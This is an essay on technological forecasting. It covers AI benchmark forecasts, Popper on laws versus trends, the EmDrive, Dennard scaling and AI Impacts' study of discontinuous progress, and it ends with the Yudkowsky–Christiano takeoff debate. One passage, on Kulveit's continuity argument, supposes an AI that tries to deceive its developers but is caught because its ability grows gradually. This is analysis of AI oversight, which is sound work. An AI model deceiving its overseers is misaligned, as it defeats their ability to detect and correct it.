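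The cause of the miss is harder to establish. The researchers who created MATH wrote in 2021 that simply making models larger would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning if existing trends continued. Minerva was very large, but Google had also trained it on a lot of mathematical text and prompted it to write out its reasoning, so the result does not show that size alone was enough. It also does not show that forecasters always underestimate AI, since progress in the same contest was slower than they expected on a benchmark for robustness, which tests whether small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a system. By the insider standard, the result was no surprise at the end of June, because the team at Google already knew its score.

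The forecast for 2025 was also too low. In September 2024 OpenAI reported a score of 94.8 percent for its model o1, nine months before the date for which the forecasters had expected about 50 percent. But anyone whose forecast for 2022 was far too low was almost bound to be too low for 2025, so the second miss adds less evidence than an independent one would.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly asks the same questions of AI experts, *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. This records public and specialist expectations before the event, so nobody has to reconstruct them later. The institute's 2026 reports cover two measures that need more careful definition than MATH did.

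LiveCodeBench Pro consists of programming competition problems sorted by difficulty. At its publication in June 2025, the best model without outside tools solved 53 percent of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. A forecast for "LiveCodeBench Pro" therefore means little unless it specifies the difficulty level and whether the model may run code or make several attempts. If a model beats a well-specified forecast, the forecasters have underestimated its ability to solve short, self-contained problems with answers that a computer can check. They may still be right about how slowly it will learn to maintain a large program for a company.

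The *80 percent time horizon*, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model can complete four times out of five. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. In METR's first study, in March 2025, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about an hour at 50 percent reliability but only about fifteen minutes at 80 percent. A forecaster who confused the two would start from a figure that was wrong by a factor of four.

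A wrong forecast of this measure is also harder to interpret than a wrong forecast of a test score. The horizon depends on which tasks METR includes and on the shape of the curve, and either can change between the forecast and the result. The forecast record should therefore name the version of the task set. A longer horizon than expected on the same tasks is evidence that forecasters underestimated how quickly models were becoming reliable at that kind of work, which is mostly programming. Readers can tell whether the forecasters also misjudged the cause only if they wrote down their reasons. A forecaster who expected slow progress because she thought developers would run short of computing power made a different mistake from one who thought more computing power would not help.

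## What the expectation rests on: laws of nature, mechanisms and historical trends

In December 2000 Intel announced that it would be able to build processors running at 10 gigahertz within five to ten years. In 2024 its fastest desktop chip reached only 6.2 gigahertz. In 2016 a NASA team reported that a sealed copper cone full of microwaves had produced thrust in a vacuum without expelling anything, which would violate the conservation of momentum. Both results surprised well-informed people. Most physicists immediately suspected the NASA measurement, but nobody wondered whether Intel was measuring its chips wrongly.

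Intel and the physicists reacted differently because Intel was relying on a thirty-year trend of chips getting faster as their parts shrank, while the physicists were relying on a law of nature.

### Popper on laws and trends

In sections 27 and 28 of *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that historicists confuse laws with trends. By historicism he meant the view that history follows laws of development from which we can predict its course. He attributed this view to Marx and John Stuart Mill, among others.

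For Popper, a law is universal, covering every case of some kind, and conditional, giving predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". A trend is a fact about one stretch of history. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes his example of a thread that snaps. To explain why it snapped, we need a law, that every thread of this structure breaks under more than one pound, and two particular facts, that this thread has that structure and that somebody hung two pounds from it. The law alone doesn't tell us that any thread will break.

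A trend, unlike a law of nature, depends on particular facts staying as they are. Marx described a tendency for the means of production to accumulate, but Popper pointed out that we should hardly expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He advised anyone who relies on a trend to keep trying to imagine conditions under which it would disappear. This advice is useful to a forecaster when she records what would count against her reasons.

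According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, so they can safely assume that the conditions will hold. No industry is like that. The encyclopedia also concludes that trends can't support predictions at all, which seems too strong. Popper accepted that some trends can be explained, and an analyst who knows what keeps a trend going, and has reason to think it will last, can surely predict from it.

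Critics have complained about Popper's treatment of other thinkers. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review, often finds it unclear who ever held the views he attacks, and *Marx, Popper, and 'historicism'* (1972) rejects his arguments against laws of historical development. What Marx believed matters little for technology, where people do call the growth in the number of transistors on a chip Moore's "law". Popper himself named technical progress among the trends that had inspired historicism.

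### Predicting future knowledge

In his 1957 preface, Popper admitted that these arguments showed historicism to be a poor method but did not refute it. He then offered what he considered a refutation, which the blogger naimisha_forest outlines in *Can we predict the future course of history?* Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. He also argued that we cannot predict by rational methods how our scientific knowledge will grow, because anyone who could say today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He concluded that we cannot predict the course of history.

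If this is right, it seems to rule out technological forecasting. To predict nuclear fission in 1935, a physicist would have had to discover it. But Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition, because he uses "future knowledge" to mean what nobody knows yet. It doesn't follow that there will be any such knowledge. The article compares him to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. It accepts that unanticipated discoveries have been common and will probably continue. That expectation is sensible, but it extrapolates a historical trend, which Popper warned against.

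The argument also applies to less of technology than it first appears to. We can predict that people will solve a problem without knowing how they will do it. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who foresaw television but didn't know how to build a set. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, although he couldn't have described the manufacturing methods of 1975. The argument also doesn't cover knowledge that somebody already has. When American analysts estimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, they were predicting when Soviet engineers would learn things that scientists at Los Alamos already knew.

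Popper conceded that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and that economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. The philosopher Richard McDonough also thinks it refutes only certain forms of historicism. The argument is most damaging to flat claims that something will never happen. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power would hold only if nobody found a better reaction, and he could not know that nobody would.

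### Generalisations with exceptions

Few generalisations about technology hold without exception, so a forecaster who accepted only Popper's universal laws would have little to use. Helmer and Rescher (1959), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, proposed a less strict standard in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*. They argued that in many fields people reason well from *quasi-laws*. A quasi-law may have exceptions, provided that each can be explained by showing that a condition for applying the law was missing, even one that nobody had thought to state. The 1960 RAND edition (Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher) counts engineering and medicine among the inexact sciences. In their summary of Helmer's work, *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, Aligica and Herritt (2009) give as his first thesis that futures studies can treat quasi-laws like physical laws.

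*Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (Lange 2002) gives an example from the eighteenth-century British navy. Only aristocrats became commissioned officers, except through an aristocrat's sponsorship, fraud, exceptional bravery as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". Someone who used this rule to guess an unknown officer's parentage would usually be right.

Lange argues that an exception clause such as "other things being equal" means something as long as people agree well enough about what counts as interference before they look at the result. Otherwise it could excuse any failure. He imagines a man named Jones who claims that he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. Jones fails, and adds that he meant except on a muddy track or with an injured leg, or something like that. When he fails again, healthy and on a dry track, he blames the fact that it is the third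 Sunday in March, which leaves his claim with no content. By contrast, the scientists who discovered Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume, did not know everything that makes real gases depart from it, but they knew enough to use it at low pressures and high temperatures.

Similarly, a forecaster might write in 2003 that solar panels will keep getting cheaper unless some raw material runs short. Panel prices stopped falling for several years from about 2004, when purified silicon was scarce, and the forecaster could fairly say that the forecast had allowed for this exception. A forecaster who thought of the silicon shortage only in 2006, after prices had stopped falling, would be closer to Jones.

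Helmer and Rescher also denied that a prediction needs the same logical form as an explanation. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, calls the view they opposed the covering-law model. On this model, we explain or predict an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts, as with Popper's thread. Helmer and Rescher thought this holds only in the exact sciences. In their view, an explanation should show why an event happened, but a prediction only has to be more credible than the alternatives. They concluded that forecasters could legitimately use expert judgement and simulation. Helmer later helped develop the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously and revise their answers after seeing the others'.

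I think they were right about prediction. A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer without knowing what causes storms. But he will be in trouble if the barometer leaks, because he doesn't know why it worked.

### A scale from laws to curve fits

Many generalisations fall between Popper's laws and the link a sailor sees between a falling barometer and a storm. *Dimensions of Scientific Law* (Mitchell, 2000) replaces the division between laws and accidents with a scale that has several dimensions, two of which matter most here. *Stability* is how lasting and widespread a generalisation's underlying conditions are. *Strength* is how reliably the result follows when those conditions hold.

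Every generalisation about the world depends on some conditions. The usual figure for acceleration in Galileo's law of falling bodies depends on the mass of the Earth, and on the Moon it is about a sixth as large. Mendel's law that each of an organism's two copies of a gene goes to half of its sex cells depends on an evolutionary history that could have gone differently. The statement that all the coins in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's pocket are copper depends on nobody adding a coin of another metal. A generalisation can also be stable across almost all conditions without being strong enough to rule out exceptions. The second law of thermodynamics applies almost everywhere, but it is statistical, so a gas could in principle sort itself into hot and cold halves, although the chance is too small to matter.

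The philosopher James Woodward added a test that is useful for technology. As Mitchell reports it, he asks which interventions we could make with the generalisation still describing the result correctly. Boyle's law passes because squeezing a gas raises its pressure, but the rule that a falling barometer precedes a storm fails because forcing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm.

Lange doubts that a scale captures what is special about laws. If all the wires on a table happen to be copper, they would still be copper even if copper did not conduct electricity, so an accident can survive a change that a law does not. He argues that the laws are different in kind because, taken together, they would hold under every supposition consistent with them. He may be right, but the scale still helps a forecaster, who needs to know what could change by 2035 and never has to plan for a world in which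 copper is an insulator.

The conservation of momentum belongs at the top, alongside the conservation of mass-energy, which Mitchell puts there. Momentum is conserved whenever no outside force acts, whether the objects are billiard balls, planets or colliding particles.

Learning curves are a much weaker basis for expecting continuity than laws of nature. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. If the first unit costs C₁, the xth unit costs C₁x⁻ᵇ, so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, which is 0.8 when b is about 0.32. The mechanism is plausible, since people get better at a job with practice, but a good fit doesn't establish it. Suppose that cumulative production grows by 40 percent a year, and that costs fall by 10 percent a year for an unrelated reason,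 such as better materials. The data would still show costs falling by about 20 percent per doubling, even though production caused none of the fall. A government that subsidised production to bring costs down would then be wasting its money. Wartime orders are a better test, because they raise production for reasons unrelated to cost.

Moore's law is even less stable. Moore revised it in 1975 to a doubling about every two years. It relates the number of components to the date, which nobody can change. People can, however, change what drives the trend, such as investment in factories and in the machines that print circuits. Their expectations also help drive it. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps showing equipment makers what chip companies would need and when, so the trend lasted partly because companies planned for it to last.

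The weakest basis for an expectation is a curve that fits the past but has no known mechanism. Eighteenth-century astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, nearly fitted the formula 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ. The formula predicted 19.6 for Uranus, which was discovered in 1781 at 19.2, and 2.8 for the asteroid Ceres, which was discovered at that distance in 1801. But it predicted 38.8 for the next planet, Neptune, which astronomers found at 30 in 1846. Because nobody had known why the formula should work, its failure taught them very little.

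The discovery of Neptune also shows how differently scientists treat a law. Uranus had been straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each assumed that the laws were correct and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. Johann Galle looked and found it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt before they blamed Newton. They might have been wrong to do so, as the case of Mercury shows. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but no such planet exists. In 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity.

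### An apparent breach of a law: the EmDrive

A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward, which leaves the total momentum unchanged. The British engineer Roger Shawyer began promoting the EmDrive around 2001. It is a closed metal cone in which microwaves bounce around, and Shawyer claimed that the microwaves push harder on the wide end than on the narrow end. Physicists replied that he had neglected the push on the sloping side wall, which cancels the difference.

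The NASA team, under Harold White, nevertheless reported 1.2 millinewtons of thrust per kilowatt of power in 2016. This is roughly the weight of an eighth of a gram, but it is about 360 times the thrust from a perfectly directed beam of light of the same power, since light carries a little momentum. It would also violate conservation of energy. The power going into a craft's motion equals its thrust multiplied by its speed. At 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, a craft travelling faster than about 830 kilometres per second would gain more energy than it used, which would make a perpetual motion machine possible.

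Martin Tajmar's group at Dresden University of Technology looked for the source of the thrust. In 2018 they reported that their balance registered nearly the same force after they had cut the microwave power entering the cone almost to nothing. The force therefore could not come from the microwaves, and they suspected that currents in the cables were interacting with the Earth's magnetic field. In 2021 they reported that a copy of the NASA device had produced a similar thrust, which they traced to heat. As the device warmed up, its mounting warped and shifted the zero point of the balance. The thrust vanished when they used a different suspension, and their measurements showed that any real thrust would have to be at least a thousand times smaller than claimed.

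This is a much better result than failing to see any thrust, because it accounts for what the NASA team saw. It also suggests that when a law seems to fail, we should check the instrument first, then look for an outside influence that nobody allowed for, and only then question the law. Thornton (2005) notes in *Karl Popper* that even Popper, for whom a single counterexample logically refutes a universal law, accepted that one conflicting observation is never enough in practice, because it may be mistaken.

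When a law fails, it usually still holds within certain limits. Mitchell's example is the conservation of matter, which Lavoisier published in 1789 and which seemed to hold without exception until the twentieth century. The Hiroshima bomb turned a little under a gram of matter into energy. Chemists still rely on Lavoisier's law because they know roughly where it stops being accurate enough.

### A broken trend with a known mechanism: Dennard scaling

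Chip designers had an unusually good reason to expect faster processors. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the effects of shrinking every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. The heat a transistor gives off as it switches is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. C falls by a factor of k, V² falls by k², and f can rise by k, so the heat from each transistor falls by k², as does its area. A chip of the same size can therefore hold k² times as many transistors, running k times as fast, and give off no more heat. If k is 1.4, each generation can have about twice as many transistors and run 40 percent faster.

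The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from 25 megahertz in 1989 to 3.8 gigahertz at the end of 2004, doubling about every two years. At that pace it would have reached nearly 4,000 gigahertz by 2024. But by the mid-2000s designers could no longer lower the voltage much below one volt, because at lower voltages transistors do not switch off fully and leak current. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks, each transistor gives off as much heat as before, and the heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Designers therefore stopped raising the clock speed and put several processors on each chip instead.

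The physics still held. CV²f still describes the heat from switching, and Dennard's result was always conditional: if the voltage falls along with the dimensions, the heat per area stays constant. The voltage stopped falling, but transistors went on shrinking, so Moore's law carried on for years. A Pentium 4 from 2004 had 125 million transistors, while Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022 has 80 billion, although on a chip about seven times as large. The two trends had looked like one for decades because both depended on smaller transistors, but only the trend in speed also needed lower voltages.

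Informed people disagreed about how long the trend in speed would last. The 1974 paper had already noted that leakage does not scale down with everything else. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive, warned that within a few years chips would give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor if designers carried on as they were. Intel had made its 10-gigahertz announcement only two months earlier. An analyst who had relied on that announcement would have had to revise her forecast in 2005, but she could have kept her understanding of the physics and checked which of the conditions the trend depended on had stopped holding.

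### Comparing the odds

Bayes' theorem shows why the same report should lead to opposite conclusions at different points on the scale. Let p be the probability, before any report, that the break is real, and e the probability of a report when there is no break. If a real break always produces a report, the odds that a reported break is real are p to (1 − p)e.

Suppose that measurement error produces a false report once in 1,000 cases, and that a law of nature has a one-in-a-million chance of really failing in a given experiment. A billion such experiments would produce 1,000 real failures and about a million false reports, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that any given report of a failure is an error. Now suppose that the prior probability of a jump in a trend is 1.4 percent, an estimate based on the history of technology. With the same rate of measurement error, 100,000 cases would produce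 1,400 real jumps and about 99 false reports, so the odds are about 14 to 1 that a reported jump is real.

Nobody can count how often laws of nature fail, so the figure of one in a million is only an illustration. The conclusion doesn't depend heavily on it, since a prior of one in 10,000 would still make error ten times as likely as a real failure. The error rate matters more for trends. If one announcement in twenty were false, because companies exaggerate or choose flattering tests, the odds would be about 3.5 to 1 against a reported jump. Reported jumps are therefore worth checking too, especially when the person reporting one has something to sell.

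Independent replication can outweigh even the prior for a law. With these numbers, a second independent report of a broken law would make the odds of a real failure about even, and a third would raise them to 1,000 to 1 in favour. By 2016 at least three groups, in Britain, China and the United States, had reported thrust from an EmDrive, but their reports did not justify such odds because they were not independent. All three groups were looking for a tiny force on a device that drew a lot of power and got hot, so they were liable to similar mistakes. Repeating an experiment with the same weakness adds very little evidence. The Dresden group learned more by changing the suspension and the power supply to see whether the force changed with them.

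### Hume's objection

An argument against treating laws and trends so differently comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who pointed out that no number of past cases proves anything about the next one. We can't prove that the future will resemble the past by pointing out that it always has, because that already assumes the past is a guide to the future. If our confidence in the conservation of momentum also comes from past cases, then perhaps a law is just a trend that has lasted longer.

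Popper accepted Hume's argument and concluded that scientists don't use induction at all. He held that they propose theories and try to refute them, and that a theory that survives could still be refuted later. *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* replies that scientific bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defend their science with sustained inductive reasoning. Popper's position is also a problem for forecasters, because they have to decide what to expect tomorrow, and the fact that a theory hasn't yet been refuted gives them little basis for deciding.

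Both laws and trends rest on induction, and neither is certain, but people have tested laws under a wider range of conditions. Physicists have checked the conservation laws in collisions between everyday objects, in the motions of planets and inside atomic nuclei. In the 1920s, electrons from radioactive nuclei seemed to carry away too little energy, and Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy inside the nucleus. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle was carrying away the rest. Experimenters detected the particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

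Moore's law is supported by decades of data, but the data come from one industry that worked mostly in silicon and had a growing market throughout. Sixty annual figures provide fewer than sixty separate tests if conditions hardly changed between them. Popper made the same point when he argued that watching a caterpillar grow, however carefully, won't tell us that it will turn into a butterfly. The evidence for learning curves is broader, because analysts have found them in many different products. But people kept buying most of these products, and one that never got cheaper might have disappeared before anyone collected the data.

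None of this answers Hume's doubt about induction, since even the most widely tested law could fail tomorrow. But that doubt applies equally to every forecast, so it gives us no reason to trust a trend as much as a law. The range of past tests also helps us judge how likely a reported violation of a law is before we examine the evidence for it. Engineers had been filling metal cavities with microwaves in particle accelerators for decades before the EmDrive, so a failure of momentum conservation in its copper cone was very unlikely. Mercury is exposed to stronger gravity from the Sun than any other planet, so astronomers had more reason to take an anomaly in its orbit seriously.

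## Why continuity is the default, and when to drop it

Even when a forecaster knows that a trend depends on conditions that could change, she still has to forecast a number for next year, and she usually gets it by extending the past rate. Forecasters call this assuming continuity, but people also use "continuity" for two other claims, and a technology can fit one of them while contradicting another.

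### Three meanings of continuity

In mathematics, a quantity changes continuously if it never jumps, but passes through every value between one level and another. In forecasting, continuity means that a metric keeps changing at about its past rate. In ordinary speech, it often means only that nothing changes very fast.

Intel's clock speeds show that fast progress is different from a break in trend. Until 2004 they doubled about every two years, which was very fast but matched the past rate. After 2004 they broke the trend by hardly changing. The land speed record broke its trend by speeding up. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the record's growth at 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars arrived and 164 miles per hour a year soon afterwards. Yet when it treated all the records as one linear trend, it found that no single record came more than ten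 years early.

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), Kulveit contrasts two cliffs. One is a step, with nothing between its two levels. The other is a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance, but it has points part of the way up. He thinks many disagreements about AI safety come down to which cliff people have in mind. If AI's ability to deceive people develops along a slope, developers will at some point have a system that tries to deceive them but is bad enough at it to get caught, and they can study it, slow down or stop. If the ability develops in a step, they will get no such warning.

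A commenter on the post asked whether the difference between continuous and discontinuous change would matter if an AI went from the level of a preschooler to far beyond any human in 24 hours. The change would be continuous, but nobody could do much with the intermediate stages. Kulveit replied that developers could still stop the training partway, and that anything able to learn so fast would probably have had remarkable predecessors. This helps only if somebody is watching closely enough to stop in time. Another commenter thought the two kinds of change become equivalent once they happen faster than people can observe and react. That seems right for anyone planning a response, though it means the same five-year change can be slow for a software company and fast for a navy that needs ten years to build a submarine.

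The mathematical sense of continuity is almost useless to a forecaster, because separate measurements can't show whether a metric jumped between two dates or climbed very steeply. The speed of a change matters for deciding how to respond, but a fast change isn't surprising if everyone could have extrapolated it.

### How often trends jump

If trends hardly ever jumped, that alone would justify assuming continuity. To find out how often they do, researchers at AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed in jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered readers a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. Where they could find historical data, they chose metrics, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean of seeds in a day. They ended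 up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge length to the strength of chess programs.

For each new data point, the researchers estimated the past rate of progress from the earlier points. They calculated how many years the advance from the previous point would have taken at that rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units 5 years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years.

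For a linear trend that rises by r units a year, the size of the jump is (y₁ − y₀)/r − t, where y₀ and y₁ are the old and new values and t is the time between them. For an exponential trend that grows by a fraction g each year, it is ln(y₁/y₀)/ln(1 + g) − t. If the metric in the example had been growing exponentially by a third of a percent a year, the same rise to 800 would be a jump of about 81 years.

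Some of the rules were matters of judgement. The researchers assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly had another shape, and they did not search for curves that fitted better. They kept the old rate as their baseline after one jump, and started a new, faster trend only after two in a row. The method does not count delayed progress as a jump. If a metric stays flat for a century and then rises at once to where the old trend would have put it, it has made a hundred years of progress in a hundred years, so the jump is zero.

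AI Impacts called a jump "substantial" at ten years and "large" at a hundred. A new point can easily miss a line drawn through sparse or erratic data, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. If it did, it counted as "robust".

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (at least 10 years) | 88 | 20 |
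| Large (at least 100 years) | 39 | 15 |
| Robust, of either size | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

More than three quarters of the 88 jumps failed the test for robustness, so much of what looks like discontinuity in old data may only be bad data. Ten events produced the 14 large and robust jumps, because one event can affect several metrics. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, raised the record speed for carrying both passengers and bombs.

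Twelve of the 38 trends (32 percent) had a large, robust jump at some point in the period studied, which for some trends was thousands of years. On average, only 1.4 percent of the new data points in a trend were jumps of this kind, or 4.9 percent in the trends that had at least one. A forecaster predicting the next measurement should start from these smaller figures.

Even these rates are probably too high, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump. If people suggest half of those 50, because jumps are memorable, and only 5 percent of the other 950, the list will have 25 trends with a jump and about 48 without. About a third of the trends on the list would then contain a jump, compared with one in twenty of all the trends. AI Impacts therefore treats its rates as an upper bound, though a loose one, because some of the trends covered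 short periods and a longer search might have found more jumps in them.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking fifty technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24 percent of the fifty. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large and robust jump, which leaves 4, or 8 percent.

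Sempere did not require a metric, so he could include technologies with poor data, but he had to rely on his own impressions. For example, he counted the transistor as a big discontinuity because a newer type was much easier to shrink than the older one. But the newer type was slower and less reliable at first, and the cost of a computation kept falling at about the same rate when it appeared. Sempere estimated the chance of a large, robust jump in any given technology at about 0.1 percent a year. AI Impacts' average was the same, one per thousand years of a trend, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Sempere's estimate used a guess of a third, which he took from AI Impacts' own figure of 32 percent.

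### Which curve to continue

All these figures depend on the past rate the researchers assumed. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, an iron passenger ship large enough to carry coal for a voyage to Australia. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships. These were a reasonable substitute because, three years before the launch, the largest ship in the world was only about 4 percent bigger than the navy's largest. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if warships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size, if they had been growing hyperbolically.

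An exponential curve takes the same time over every doubling, while a hyperbolic curve doubles faster each time and goes to infinity at a fixed date. If that date is twenty years away, the curve will pass every possible ship size before then, so no ship could be more than twenty years ahead of the trend. Using a hyperbola near its end date therefore almost rules out finding a large jump.

The hyperbola does fit the warships better. The researchers found 11 substantial jumps in tonnage and 6 in displacement between 1637 and 1876 when they used linear or exponential trends, and none when they used a hyperbola. But anyone who tries enough curves will eventually find one that removes the jumps, so a better test is how well each curve predicted later ships. The hyperbola implied that ships of the *Great Eastern*'s size would be normal by about 1870, and the exponential curve implied about 2250.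 Both were wrong, since nobody put a larger ship into service until about 1900.

Analysts can run a similar test without waiting forty years by fitting each curve to part of the data and seeing how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does this for four measures of AI progress. On three of them, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. The best predictions came from two lines, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The two lines are more informative than a single upward-bending curve because they point to a cause, but nobody could have drawn the second line before the first reasoning models came out in 2024.

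The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of curve. AI Impacts found that the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at the time. The all-time record had risen only about 23 metres between the Great Pyramid and the Washington Monument, so its past rate of growth was tiny. The record for standing structures had fallen as medieval spires collapsed or burned down, and by the nineteenth century it was rising again quite quickly. The horizontal axis also matters. Kulveit points out that the jump in computer Go in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion, looks much smaller when plotted against the effort spent on learning than against time.

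In 1955 Nelson Goodman gave this difficulty its best-known form. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Hume had asked why the past should be a guide to the future at all, while Goodman asked which past regularities we should expect to continue.

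Goodman's answer was to prefer terms like "green", which people have long used successfully in predictions. By the same reasoning, a forecaster should normally try an exponential curve before a hyperbola, because exponential curves have worked for so many technologies. This habit is sensible, but it did not work for the *Great Eastern*. If two reasonable curves give very different forecasts, it is better to report both.

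### Why trends persist

A forecaster who knows why trends usually continue can see where the default is least reliable. The usual explanation is that progress consists of many small improvements. Suppose an engine's efficiency gain in a year comes from 100 independent improvements, and the standard deviation of their sizes is as large as their average. The large and small ones partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the year's total is only 10 percent of its average (one divided by the square root of 100). With four improvements, it would be 50 percent.

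The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. On average, large and robust jumps accounted for only 14 percent of the total progress in AI Impacts' trends, even though the sample favoured jumps. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress in the energy of particle accelerators or the capacity of telecommunication cables. But the calculation assumes that the improvements are independent. Each generation of faster chips had relied on lower voltages, so when the voltage stopped falling, the gains in speed all stopped together.

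Another explanation is that people have already taken the large, easy gains. In a discussion with Ngo and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that large improvements take more work in areas that more people have already searched, and that more people search where the returns are bigger. If a cheap change could double the output of a chip factory, some engineer would probably have made it by now.

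AI Impacts sorted its metrics in a way that allows a rough test of this. Sixteen measured a desirable feature of a product that is far from its whole purpose, such as the size of the largest ship, and 13 of these jumped substantially. Another six came closer to measuring what a product is for, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. Only two of these jumped substantially, and neither jump was large. Christiano would expect this, since people presumably put more effort into a product's purpose than into any one feature. However, six trends are very few, and several of the 16 are overlapping measures of tall structures, with thousands of years in which to jump.

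Explosives are the clearest exception. Chemists had strong reasons to look for more powerful ones, but by 1940 they had made little progress beyond TNT. Their failure was good evidence that chemistry had little more to offer, but it wasn't evidence about uranium. Heavy effort uses up the gains from mechanisms that people already know, but as Rob Bensinger, another participant in Christiano and colleagues' discussion, points out, even a perfectly efficient market can't reflect physics that nobody has discovered.

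Continuity is a practical baseline because a critic can recalculate the projection from published data and see whether the forecaster has chosen a convenient curve. Forecasters also defend continuity by saying that nothing can count as a departure without a baseline, which was the role of Kahn's surprise-free projection. They are right that we need a baseline, but this doesn't show that it should be continuity, since a projection that every cost will halve tomorrow would also give us something to depart from.

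### Yudkowsky and Christiano on which metrics matter

Even if a metric rises smoothly, it may not be the one that matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pressed this objection in a long exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They were arguing about Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, in which he predicted that AI would transform the economy gradually, with world output doubling within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That article sums up Christiano's reasoning as the common-sense idea that if someone can build an impressive thing today, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier.

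Yudkowsky accepts that there will always be an earlier, slightly worse version of any new technology. About an hour before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had a nuclear pile that could sustain a chain reaction, they had one that almost could. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but he says these were not machines that flew 80 percent slower. He thinks that after any breakthrough, however abrupt, people will be able to look back and find precursors that make it seem gradual. He also thinks a precursor with 95 percent of the technology may have less than 10 percent of the effect. As far as he knows, no currency launched a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

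Yudkowsky's most important example is the human brain. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our biological equipment for thinking, but they have far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. Christiano had already answered in his essay that evolution improves reproductive success gradually, while abilities it isn't selecting for, such as building power stations, can change very quickly as a side effect. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why the human case might not apply, but gives no positive reason to expect a smooth path. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to a brain opened up a huge range of new abilities, and AI developers might find something similar.

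Both replies are reasonable. If developers pay for usefulness, they have an incentive to find and sell each partial improvement, an incentive that was absent in evolution, but they can do so only if partial improvements exist.

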